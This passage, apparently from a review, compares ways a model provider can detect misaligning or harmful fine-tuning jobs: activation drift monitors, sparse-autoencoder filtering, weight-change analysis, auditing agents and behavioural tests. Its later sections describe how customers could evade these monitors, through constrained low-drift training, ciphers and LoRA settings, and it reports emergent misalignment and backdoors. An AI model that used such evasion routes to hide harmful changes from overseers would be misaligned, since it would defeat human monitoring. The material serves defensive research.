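The monitor's trait directions apparently capture something that accompanies misalignment in these runs rather than misalignment itself. Other researchers have found a direction that makes Qwen2.5 14B misaligned when added to the hidden states. In the earlier version of the study, only 0.34% of that direction's squared length fell within the space of the seven traits, about as much as for a random direction. The monitor can still detect misalignment as long as the signal it captures and misalignment keep occurring together.

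The result doesn't depend heavily on the grader. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the answers, all 36 final checkpoints in the test set kept the same label. The monitor also agreed 96.4% of the time with a separate behavioural test, which used 140 prompts and its own grader. On Qwen, however, the monitor missed about a fifth of the checkpoints that this test labelled unsafe.

### Timing

The alarm usually went off when the behaviour changed, and seldom before. In each of the 24 dangerous test runs, Nghiem and colleagues compared the first checkpoint where more than 6% of answers were misaligned with the first checkpoint that set off an alarm. The alarm came first in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Its average lead was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero.

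The checkpoints were ten steps apart, so the comparison can't resolve smaller differences in timing. The monitor's longest lead was 20 steps and its longest delay was ten. Its warnings were most consistent for Llama trained on risky financial advice, with an average lead of ten steps.

In Huang and colleagues' single run, drift started to rise about 500 steps before the loss on alignment data did. The 24 runs here give little evidence that this is typical, so a provider shouldn't expect advance warning. Even without it, an alarm would help, because the provider could return to the previous checkpoint, and because the alternative is to generate and grade answers every ten steps.

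All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed the threshold, so each could count as an early warning. None of the 12 harmless runs set off an alarm.

### The same prompts with harmless answers

Every dangerous test run used advice and every harmless one used numbers, so the monitor might have been reacting to the subject. The team therefore built a matched control from a dataset whose answers endorse recklessness in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. For each seed, the harmful and harmless runs used the same 1,000 prompts and differed only in the answers.

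| Model | Misaligned answers, harmful / harmless run | Trait drift, harmful / harmless run | Predicted rate, harmful / harmless run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% / 0.0% | 0.23 / 0.08 | 14.7% / 4.3% |
| Llama 8B | 22.2% / 0.0% | 0.57 / 0.41 | 16.3% / 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% / 0.5% | 0.28 / 0.18 | 6.4% / 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% / 0.0% | 0.39 / 0.12 | 16.3% / 0.6% |

The drift column gives the length of the seven-number vector at the last checkpoint. In Llama, harmless training moved the traits about 72% as far as harmful training did. Harmless drift in Llama exceeded harmful drift in each of the other three models, so no single limit on length could work for all four models.

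At the final checkpoint, the forest flagged ten of the 12 harmful runs and none of the 12 harmless ones. Both misses were Qwen runs in which misalignment was only just above the threshold. Across all checkpoints, the forest missed six of the 96 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged two of the 216 safe ones.

This is the study's best evidence that the monitor responds to the harmfulness of an answer and not just to a new subject or style. The forest had not been trained on sports data, either. But the control also shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the threshold will work. With a linear regressor, the AUROC for Mistral was 1.0, meaning that every safe checkpoint ranked below every unsafe one. The monitor still flagged all 45 of Mistral's safe checkpoints, because it predicted more than 6% for each.

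### Full fine-tuning and larger models

The team calibrated the monitors on LoRA runs and tested them on 36 full fine-tuning runs on the three test datasets. The forest missed 21.7% of 382 dangerous checkpoints and raised no false alarms. Its AUROC was still 0.93, so its ranking of checkpoints transferred to full fine-tuning better than its alarm threshold did. A threshold of 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but the team could find that threshold only by using the test labels.

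The main difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning seems to be the speed of drift. Under LoRA, drift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps, whereas under full fine-tuning it levelled off by step 10, and the forest then predicted rates that were too low. Some data also had different effects. Number sequences were harmless under LoRA, but under full fine-tuning they raised Llama's rate of misaligned answers to 9.3%, and the monitor missed all 23 of the resulting dangerous checkpoints.

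For the two kinds of bad advice, the direction of drift was almost the same under full fine-tuning and LoRA, with a median cosine of 0.98. This seems to conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that full fine-tuning on insecure code moved Qwen2.5-32B away from the misaligned persona while LoRA moved it closer. The different training data may explain the discrepancy. In their experiments, bad medical advice misaligned the instruction-tuned model under both methods (22.1% for full fine-tuning and 25.1% for LoRA), but insecure code misaligned it only under LoRA. The trait study included no full fine-tuning runs on insecure code, so it can't show whether the two methods also agree there.

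Transfer to an untried model was unreliable. Calibrated only on data from the four smaller models, the forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of Qwen2.5 14B. On Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size, it missed none and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe checkpoints. A provider could not know in advance which result to expect. A linear regressor varied less, missing 34.5% of dangerous checkpoints on Qwen and none on Phi-4.

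Recalibrating on Qwen2.5 14B's own runs sharply reduced the forest's miss rate, to 16.4%, with no false alarms. That miss rate is still about nine times the one in the main test. Both models are also small compared with those that hosted services offer, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code becomes more severe as model size increases (correlation 0.67). Nobody has reported how the trait monitor performs on a model of 70 billion parameters or more.

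A provider would face the same question each time it updated its base model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that such monitors depend on the geometry of one checkpoint, and that earlier research had not systematically tested whether they stay reliable after routine updates.

### Long harmless jobs

The main runs were short, so Nghiem and colleagues also trained the four models for 626 steps on 5,000 examples of either risky financial advice or Alpaca data. The share of misaligned answers from the Alpaca models stayed below 6% throughout. An alarm that used only the distance along the main drift axis still flagged about 69% of their checkpoints, because harmless drift keeps accumulating.

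The team solved this with a new alarm that takes three inputs: the distance along the main axis, the step number, and the distance divided by the step number. A logistic regression turns these into a probability of danger, and the alarm goes off above 50%. The team also added one long harmless job, a 1,680-step run on customer-support conversations, to the alarm's calibration data, where it works much like a reference path.

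The step-aware alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in the long runs on financial advice. On Alpaca, it raised no false alarms for Llama, Mistral or Qwen and flagged 2.8% of Gemma's checkpoints.

However, the monitor worked well only within a narrow range of alarm lines. With a line of 40%, it would have flagged 25.0% of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and with a line of 60%, it would have missed 26.4% of Llama's dangerous ones. Adding the full trait profile made the monitor less accurate. A version with all seven traits and the step number flagged 95.0% of Llama's Alpaca checkpoints. The extra detail helped in short runs, but it apparently led the regressor to fit peculiarities of the short calibration jobs.

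A single harmless job also seems a small basis for judging what is normal. The team varied the random seed of the customer-support run, but not its subject, learning rate or batch size, all of which a customer can change.

### Models that start out misaligned

A customer may fine-tune a model that an earlier job has already damaged. To simulate this, the team merged the changes from an insecure-code run into Mistral. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on the other datasets. The original monitor never raised an alarm, even when more than 25% of answers were misaligned.

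The drift formula probably accounts for some of this, since it subtracts the hidden states at the start of the run. The damage from the first job becomes part of the baseline, so the monitor measures only what the second job adds. Measuring from the original aligned model might help, but the trial did not test this.

After the team recalibrated the monitor on the damaged model, it had the opposite problem and flagged every checkpoint when the danger line was anywhere from 5% to 15%. It was useful only when the team raised the line both for sounding the alarm and for counting a checkpoint as dangerous. At 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. There were only nine test runs, so the 95% interval for the share missed is wide, from 0% to 53%. Most providers would have little use for a monitor set to accept 20% misaligned answers. These results are a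 reason to test the starting model's behaviour before relying on drift from it.

### The need for dangerous examples

The biggest weakness appeared when the team repeated the calibration, leaving out one of the four datasets at a time and testing the forest on the omitted dataset. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of dangerous and safe checkpoints classified correctly, was 71.7%, compared with 98.1% on the main test set. Test data are usually harder than calibration data, so this gap suggests that the main test was unusually easy.

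Most of the failures involved bad medical advice. When the calibration data included none, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous medical checkpoints on Llama and 100% on Qwen and Gemma.

A further experiment shows why. The team removed all three kinds of bad advice from the calibration data and tested on them. They kept insecure code, jailbroken answers, number sequences and mathematics, and added the reckless sports data. The monitor then missed 7.6% of 316 dangerous checkpoints, which is respectable for a kind of harm that it had no examples of. When they removed the sports data as well, it missed 68.0%:

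| Model | Dangerous calibration checkpoints without sports data | Dangerous test checkpoints missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3 8B | 3 | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 100.0% |

For Qwen and Gemma, this result was guaranteed. If no calibration checkpoint exceeds 6%, the forest can't predict more than 6%, so the alarm can't go off whatever the hidden states are. Mistral's calibration data included many dangerous checkpoints from other sources, and its monitor transferred almost perfectly to bad advice. So the calibration data need to include misaligned models, but not necessarily models trained on the same kind of bad data.

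Such examples may be hard to obtain. Training on insecure code or jailbroken answers produced no dangerous checkpoints in Qwen or Gemma. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found that Qwen2.5 7B and 14B gave at most about 2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code, at every LoRA rank they tried. A provider would have to deliberately misalign each of its models in several ways and keep enough checkpoints from each attempt. Building such a reference from misaligned models would take more work than building the benign one that a statistical test uses.

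A regressor that can extrapolate, such as a linear one, would avoid the ceiling, but in these experiments it was usually less accurate. Testing each job against harmless jobs alone would also avoid the ceiling.

### Undisguised data and the labels

The trial's harmful datasets were openly harmful and contained no good examples. Every example in the financial dataset, for instance, was risky advice. Customers' files are more likely to mix some bad examples with many good ones, which can change what a model learns. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they reworded one of those questions, about being bored, to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

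The same pattern appeared with insecure code mixed into ordinary conversations. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned if the system prompt told the model to answer in the form of a Python string. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code.

The trait study would label such models safe, because it relies on the usual questions. The problem may affect even its harmless test runs, which used the "evil numbers" sequences from the original study of emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues cite that dataset as an early case of conditional misalignment. Some of the 12 runs counted as true negatives may therefore have produced models that misbehave when a question resembles the training data. The 72 questions and 115 probe prompts would probably not reveal this misbehavior.

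The labels also leave out lost refusals. Many providers worry about models trained to obey any instruction, yet such training produced no checkpoints labelled dangerous in Qwen or Gemma. Alpaca counts as harmless in the long runs, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples badly weakened refusals. If the Alpaca models in the trait study lost their refusals to a similar extent, the step-aware alarm missed a loss of alignment by staying silent, even though it was correct about emergent misalignment. Training on the mathematics dataset GSM8K also produced nine dangerous checkpoints in Mistral, and a monitor calibrated on the other three datasets missed all nine.

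A controlled trial like this can establish that the signal exists. The matched sports data make it hard to argue that the monitor detects only a change of subject, and the comparison with drift length shows that the choice of direction matters. The trial can also rank detectors fairly, since all of them were tested on the same checkpoints. But its error rates of about 2% apply to small models that start out aligned, short LoRA jobs, harm that resembles the calibration data, and customers who did not try to hide it, so a provider should treat those rates as close to the best case.

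## Trials of detectors that judge the finished model

A provider can also examine the model once, after training ends and before the customer can use it. This way it cannot stop a bad job early, but it makes one decision per job instead of ten or more, so it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm and can run slower checks.

### CANARY's filtered drift

In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) makes the strongest claim for judging a finished model by its hidden states, which is that they can reveal harmful training data even when only 1% of the examples are harmful and the model's answers still look normal.

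For each of 10 to 30 prompts on the customer's subject, Parekh subtracts the base model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's, both taken at the last token in a middle layer. The difference, Δh, combines everything that training changed, including tone and formatting. CANARY tries to filter out changes such as these with a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few features. Its encoder computes the hidden state's activation on each of a long list of features and sets all but the largest few activations to zero. Its decoder then adds up the remaining features' directions, each weighted by its activation. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a style of punctuation. Parekh trained one autoencoder for each base model, and each reproduced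 between 74% and 88% of the variance in its model's hidden states.

The score for a prompt x is

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh)))‖²

where Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder, and the mask sets style features to zero. To find these features, Parekh exaggerates the difference between the two models and picks the features whose activation falls most. They turned out to be features that are active on most text and reflect formatting and register. The provider averages S over the prompts and compares the result with scores from harmless jobs.

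Suppose a harmless job shifts the hidden state by 4 along a formatting feature and by 0.1 along a feature for reckless advice, while a harmful job shifts it by 3 and 0.5. If the two features are at right angles, the squared lengths of the shifts are 16.01 and 9.25, so the harmless job looks worse. Masking the formatting feature reduces the scores to 0.01 and 0.25, so the harmful job now scores higher. Real features are harder to separate. The autoencoder was also trained on hidden states, not on differences between them, so its 74% to 88% score doesn't show how accurately it reconstructs Δh.

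In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, of which 1% to 20% was harmful. CANARY distinguished these models from clean fine-tunes with an AUROC of 1.000 at every percentage of harmful data. When legal persona text or random tokens replaced the harmful advice at the same rates, the AUROC was about 0.5. In one run with 5% harmful data, the score crossed the alarm threshold at the first saved checkpoint.

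Generating text from an exaggerated version of the fine-tuned model revealed no harm until the harmful share reached 7.5%. But the test used only 30 prompts, and a model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time would have about a 21% chance of giving none in 30.

### Doubts about the perfect score

*CANARY*'s abstract attributes the 1% result to four model architectures, but that result comes only from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen. Parekh tested the other three, which have 1 to 2 billion parameters, at higher shares of harmful data. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the AUROC was about 0.82 when 5% of the data was harmful. Hosted models are usually far larger than any of these.

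The AUROC also appears to compare prompts rather than jobs. Parekh scores each prompt and compares the scores from a suspect checkpoint with those from a clean one. An AUROC of 1.000 means that every prompt showed more drift in the contaminated model than any prompt did in the clean one. This could happen with any two models that had drifted by clearly different amounts. Parekh used several random seeds, but prompts from the same job are not independent, so the narrow confidence interval (0.997 to 1.000) is not a reliable measure of how often a new harmless job would look dangerous.

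Parekh also did not measure the false positive rate. Parekh sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average clean score and gives the rate as below 2.5% "by construction". This is true if the scores are normally distributed and their true mean and standard deviation are known. If a provider estimated both from five harmless jobs, about 7% of new harmless jobs would exceed the threshold, even if the scores were normally distributed.

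Parekh offers a formula for the smallest share of harmful data, r*, that CANARY can detect at a target AUROC:

r* = Φ⁻¹(target AUROC) · σ√2 / c

Here σ is the standard deviation of clean scores, c is the rise in score per unit of harmful share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reported limits are about 0.3% for the small Qwen model and 4.5% for SmolLM2, whose clean scores vary much more. By Parekh's estimate, a file with 3% harmful examples could go undetected on SmolLM2.

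The formula doesn't fit the Qwen results well. Parekh gives σ as 0.59 and c as about 25. With these values, the limit for an AUROC of 0.95 is 5.5%, and the predicted AUROC at 1% is only 0.62, although the measured AUROC was 1.000. The formula also assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share. In the experiment, the gap between clean and contaminated scores barely grew, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% to 3.67 at 20%, so CANARY may have been responding to some other difference between the clean runs and the rest. The legal and random texts scored like clean data, which makes the simplest such explanations less likely. But they don't show how CANARY would score an entire job on a different subject, and a provider's benign reference would consist of such jobs.

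It is also unclear how much the autoencoder adds. In a separate task, Parekh used the scores to pick out individual harmful prompts. CANARY's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the raw length of Δh. KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ, also reached 0.96 and needs no autoencoder. Parekh argues that the autoencoder is useful because it shows which features changed. Setting 16 of them to zero cut the small Qwen model's harmful answers from 70% to 10%.

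### Conflicting results on larger models

CANARY's results conflict with those of the autoencoder baseline in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, which missed 31.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 19.9% of safe ones.

Parekh counts any model trained on harmful examples as dangerous, even if it never misbehaves, while the trait-space study counts only models that give misaligned answers. The trait-space study averaged the hidden states over prompts before encoding them. CANARY squares each prompt's shift before combining them, so shifts in opposite directions can't cancel out. The trait-space study's regression also had to predict misalignment on datasets not used to fit it, whereas CANARY had the easier task of comparing contaminated and clean versions of the same medical data.

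The training method may also matter. The trait-space study used LoRA, while Parekh's main runs apparently changed all the weights. In one of several attempts to evade the detector, Parekh switched to LoRA with r = 4, and the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Hosted services commonly use LoRA for every customer.

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of CANARY on LoRA fine-tunes of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each job trained for 100 updates on 100 examples, so a 1% share of harmful examples meant a single one, repeated about 16 times. For each model and each share up to 10%, they scored whole checkpoints, ten contaminated and ten harmless. CANARY's AUROC was 0.548 at 1%, close to chance, and no higher than 0.793 at any share.

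Bao and colleagues changed the models, the data and the training method at once, so their test was not an exact replication. But it is closer to a hosted service than Parekh's, and it includes the cases a provider would have to decide on. The perfect score at 1% therefore seems unlikely to hold for hosted jobs.

### Reading the weights directly

The provider also holds both sets of weights and can compare them without running any prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this with a method called WeightWatch. They subtract the base model's matrices from the fine-tuned model's and split each difference ΔW into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

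ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix into parts. Each part responds to one input direction v and adds to the output along one direction u, with strength σ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 output directions with the largest σ from each of two matrices per layer, because they expect these to carry the behaviour that training added.

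WeightWatch finds its directions without prompts but needs them to detect bad behaviour. It records how closely hidden states align with each direction in ordinary chats, then flags any text that produces a value outside the usual range. Zhong and Raghunathan tried it on nine sets of models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight sets, it flagged at least 93% of completions that followed a trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of completions that followed a trigger, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats.

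A model has no traffic to monitor before release, so Zhong and Raghunathan run a million stored transcripts through it and inspect the ones that align most strongly with each direction. This can't reveal a backdoor if none of the transcripts contains its trigger. They assume that the auditor lacks the training data. A host may be better placed because it has the customer's file, which would normally contain the trigger. The host could run that file through the model and look for outliers, though Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this.

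*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tests a related statistic that requires no transcripts. It divides σ₁² by the sum of all the σᵢ² to get the share of the squared weight change that lies in its strongest component. This share distinguished 57 published models with refusals removed from 37 harmless edits with an AUROC of 0.90. A hidden-state measure, which compares how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction before and after the edit, had an AUROC of 0.84. Combining the two gave 0.95.

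Hurtado's result may not transfer to hosted fine-tuning. People usually make such models by editing the refusal direction out of the weights, which leaves an unusually concentrated change. Hosted customers can't edit the weights directly. LoRA also limits how spread out a change can be. With r = 1, ΔW has only one part, so the share is 1 for harmless and harmful jobs alike.

Bao and colleagues instead compare a job's weight change with known examples, in a method they call TRACE. They first train reference jobs on three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary tasks. They average the weight changes of the compliant jobs into μ_C and those of the other two kinds, with equal weight, into μ_N. For a new job, they find the non-negative numbers γ_C and γ_N that bring γ_Cμ_C + γ_Nμ_N closest to its weight change. The score is

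γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

so a job that fits best with 0.3 of the compliant average and 0.9 of the other one scores 0.25.

In the comparison with harmless jobs, the AUROCs were:

| Harmful share of data | CANARY | WeightWatch | Size of weight change | TRACE |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.548 | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.718 |
| 5% | 0.650 | 0.484 | 0.605 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.768 | 0.534 | 0.665 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 0.735 | 0.810 | 0.963 | 1.000 |

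The WeightWatch column is not a fair test of the original method. The team turned WeightWatch's decomposition into a score for whole models, and applied it to different matrices because those were the only ones their LoRA jobs changed.

Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, one with compliant answers and one with refusals. TRACE distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.988, so it was detecting more than harmful subjects. It also worked on data from sources that the reference jobs had not used.

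TRACE usually rated backdoored models as safer than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.232. Adding 24 backdoored reference jobs per model raised the AUROC to 0.721. Like the trait-space monitor, TRACE depends on dangerous examples that resemble the harm it has to detect.

TRACE's labels, like CANARY's, describe the training data rather than the model's behaviour. Across checkpoints, TRACE's score still rose with the success rate of attacks that try to elicit harmful answers. After Bao and colleagues controlled for the type of data and the stage of training, the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.52 for three models and −0.18 for Mistral. Harmless data that can weaken refusals, such as Alpaca, might therefore get a low score even when they do weaken them.

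### An agent that investigates the job

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses a language model as the detector, so it can investigate suspicious findings instead of looking for the same signs in every job. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, can read the customer's examples, request a summary of the whole file, question the original and fine-tuned models, run code, and run a test of 330 harmful requests. It then rates the job's risk from 0 to 10.

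One attack teaches a model to converse in a cipher, so that harmful requests and answers look like gibberish. In one audit, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and sent an encoded question about making a bomb to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model replied in cipher with a harmful answer, which the agent decoded. A fixed set of probe prompts in plain English would not include a question like this.

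Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks on OpenAI models:

- two that make the model comply when a particular system prompt is present
- two ciphers
- insecure code, with and without a backdoor
- a file with 1% harmful examples
- number sequences generated by a misaligned model

Five harmless jobs served as controls: Alpaca, another set of general instructions, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, over 1,400 audits in total.

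| Tools | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful-request test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus a harmful-request test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus a data summary and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

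The standard test on its own did poorly, because many of these models misbehave only when a request has a particular form. An adapted version, which can add the suspicious system prompt, trigger or cipher to all 330 requests, more than doubled the detection rate. The summary helped the agent find the 1% of examples that were harmful, which it could easily miss when reading one line at a time.

The headline result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate, rests on only five harmless models, each audited 20 times. Both rates are percentages of audits, not jobs, so 1% is a single false alarm. Allowing no false alarms cuts the detection rate to 6.2%. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and repeated audits of the same five models are not independent. A provider would learn more about false positives by auditing 100 different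 harmless jobs once each.

Some of the high scores for harmless jobs had some justification. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. But the protein data got high scores because the agent mistook it for false medical information. Egler and colleagues also point out that a capable auditor can jailbreak a harmless model, so a stronger agent could raise more false alarms as well as catch more attacks.

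Repeating the audit seems to help. In another version, a supervising agent read the reports of ten audits and then investigated further. Using only the training data and questions to the models, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%. A single audit with these tools cost about $1, while the fine-tuning job cost $120 on average. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a current model would probably be better at decoding and testing attacks.

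The agent never saw hidden states or weights. Egler and colleagues suggest adding tools to inspect them, which could give the agent a reason to keep looking when the data and answers seem normal.

### A behavioural test that measures its own error

A provider will usually want to confirm any alarm by checking the model's answers, which vary from one sample to the next. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) measures how large a change in behaviour must be to stand out from this variation. He uses "disposition" to mean stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

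The instrument consists of 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting oversight, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. A second model classifies each answer as aligned or not. In the null test, each model answers everything twice without being changed, so any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for two of the 40 models and settings tested, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

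Kaplan uses this noise to calculate the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time. This minimum was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from the tested models.

Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He tested the model with and without extended reasoning before it answered, and used the trait-space study's published code to read its hidden states.

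| Harmful share of data | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Drift on the power-seeking trait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

The first two columns of results cover the self-interest questions. All three columns measure change from a model trained only on correct advice, and the third gives drift as a percentage of its value at a 100% harmful share.

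A model trained on data that were three-quarters harmful would have passed a standard behavioural test with reasoning on. However, its hidden states had already moved most of the way, and its answers had also changed when reasoning was off. This is good evidence, at least in one small model, that hidden states can reveal a change that such a test misses. A provider that relies on answers alone should test with reasoning both on and off.

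The trait readings were much less sensitive than CANARY is reported to be. At a 7.5% harmful share, the power-seeking reading had moved by −1% of its full range, well within the noise. Repeating the prompts would give the same hidden states, so Kaplan measured the noise by training the model twice on the same data with different random seeds. Some readings differed between the two runs by about 20% of their full range.

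Training on correct advice also caused a lot of drift. It shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the harmful content's additional effect, but did not make the model's answers on self-interest less aligned. Kaplan therefore recommends training a second model without the questionable data and comparing the two. A customer who doubts part of a file can do that, but a host would first have to know which examples to leave out.

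The comparison can also hide a loss of alignment. With reasoning off, the Qwen model trained on correct advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original, and a Llama model refused them 19 points less often. Using such a model as the baseline subtracts this loss from the result, so a provider that cares about refusals must also compare the finished model with the original.

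## Stress tests against customers who try to stay unnoticed

Most of the trials described so far did not involve adaptive customers, who know or guess how the monitor works and try to evade it. Their success depends largely on who runs the training code.

### What a hosted customer controls

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes an attacker who has downloaded an open model and chooses the data, the training objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. A hosted customer has much less control. In the threat model of *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), the customer uploads a dataset and picks settings such as the learning rate, and the provider does the rest. This customer can't configure the optimiser to avoid drift, and can influence the hidden states only through the training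 examples and those few settings.

With a closed model, the customer sees the training loss and whether the provider released the result, but never the hidden states or the alarm score. This limited feedback offers less protection when the base model is open, because the customer can practice evading detection on a private copy.

Most published stress tests give the attacker more control than a hosted customer has. A statistic that fails such a test might still work for a host, though relying on that would be unwise.

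### Harm without extra drift

The worst result for drift monitors comes from *Safety Anchor* by Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples while constraining the optimiser to keep hidden states in every layer close to the original model's. Between steps 120 and 480, drift stayed at about 35, but the share of harmful answers to malicious questions rose from 12% to 59%. Harmless training on sentiment labelling, run without the constraint, produced more drift than the harmful training.

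No upper limit on the size of drift can stop the harmful job without also stopping the harmless one. A control chart wouldn't help either, because the drift barely changed while the harm grew nearly fivefold. If harmless jobs typically drift further, a CUSUM measured against them would stay at zero. MMD with the usual wide bandwidth probably has the same weakness, since in high dimensions it mostly measures the length of the mean shift. The result is also evidence against Vaccine's conjecture that limiting drift protects alignment.

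Distance in the weights failed in the same way. In another constrained run, the weights were 0.90 from the original at step 60 and 0.88 at step 600, while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training moved the weights by more than 2. Lu and colleagues also ran harmful training eight times, each time confined to a narrow, randomly chosen set of possible weight changes. All eight models gave harmful answers more than 65% of the time, and their weight changes were almost at right angles to one another. A job whose weight change looks nothing like a known harmful one can therefore still be harmful.

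One reason not to give up on hidden states because of this is that Lu and colleagues constrained the optimiser directly, which a hosted customer usually can't do. The customer would need a training file on which ordinary training happened to take a low-drift route. The experiment shows that such routes exist, but not that data alone can lead a model onto them.

A small total drift can also be large in the direction that matters. Suppose all 35 units lay along the refusal direction. If a harmless job's drift were unrelated to refusal, only about 1/64 of its length would lie along that direction, so the job would have to drift about 2,240 units to match. Lu and colleagues report only average distances, so their result shows that the size of the drift is not a reliable signal, but it doesn't test whether the direction is.

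A provider might also treat unusually small drift as suspicious. A chart with a lower limit as well as an upper one could flag a job that learns its training data over 600 steps while its hidden states hardly move. Low learning rates also produce small drift, so the provider would have to compare jobs with similar settings. This idea seems to be untested.

### The last hidden state on harmful questions

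Lu and colleagues propose narrowing the monitoring to the last layer's hidden state. The middle layers can compute the same answer in many ways, but the result always passes through that state, which has to change for the model to stop refusing a question.

The safety-anchor defence keeps the last hidden state at the end of a few harmful questions, the anchors, close to its original value during fine-tuning. Across four tasks with 10% harmful data, an average of 5.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 70.7% without a defence, and task performance was about the same. On one task, a single anchor reduced the share from 67.8% to about 6%. Harmful questions the model had not seen lay closer to an anchor than harmless ones did (average distances of 2.5 and 6.8), which may explain why one anchor was enough.

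Constraining an earlier layer did not prevent harmful answers. Their share was 76.8% with the constraint at layer 2 and still 55.9% at layer 30 of 32. Lu and colleagues attribute this to later layers rebuilding whatever the constraint blocks. Low drift in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence of safety, which is a problem for CANARY because it monitors a middle layer.

The argument for the last layer supports a defence better than an alarm. In these runs, models kept refusing when their last hidden states stayed put, but that doesn't show that they stop refusing whenever those states move. Harmless jobs can move them too, for example by teaching a new answer format, and Lu and colleagues give no false positive rate for an alarm based on that movement. The refusal margin that Guo and colleagues measured, which compares the scores of refusal and compliance tokens, seems a better statistic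 because it changes only when the movement affects the choice between them.

The last hidden state of the prompt determines the probabilities of only the first token of the answer. A model could open with something neutral and comply with a harmful request a sentence later, so a provider would need to read further into the answer. Harmful anchors may also miss emergent misalignment, which appears in replies to innocent questions. The simulated customers in these experiments trained on harmful data in the ordinary way and did not try to evade the anchors.

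### CANARY's robustness claims

Parekh claims that CANARY, which filters each prompt's drift through a sparse autoencoder, is fully robust to two adaptive attacks and partly robust to a third. All the tests used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Change to the harmful job | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.000 |
| Harmful answers rewritten in a clinical tone | 1.000 |
| Noise added to the weight updates | 0.953 to 0.980 |
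| LoRA with r = 4 | 0.815 to 0.862 |

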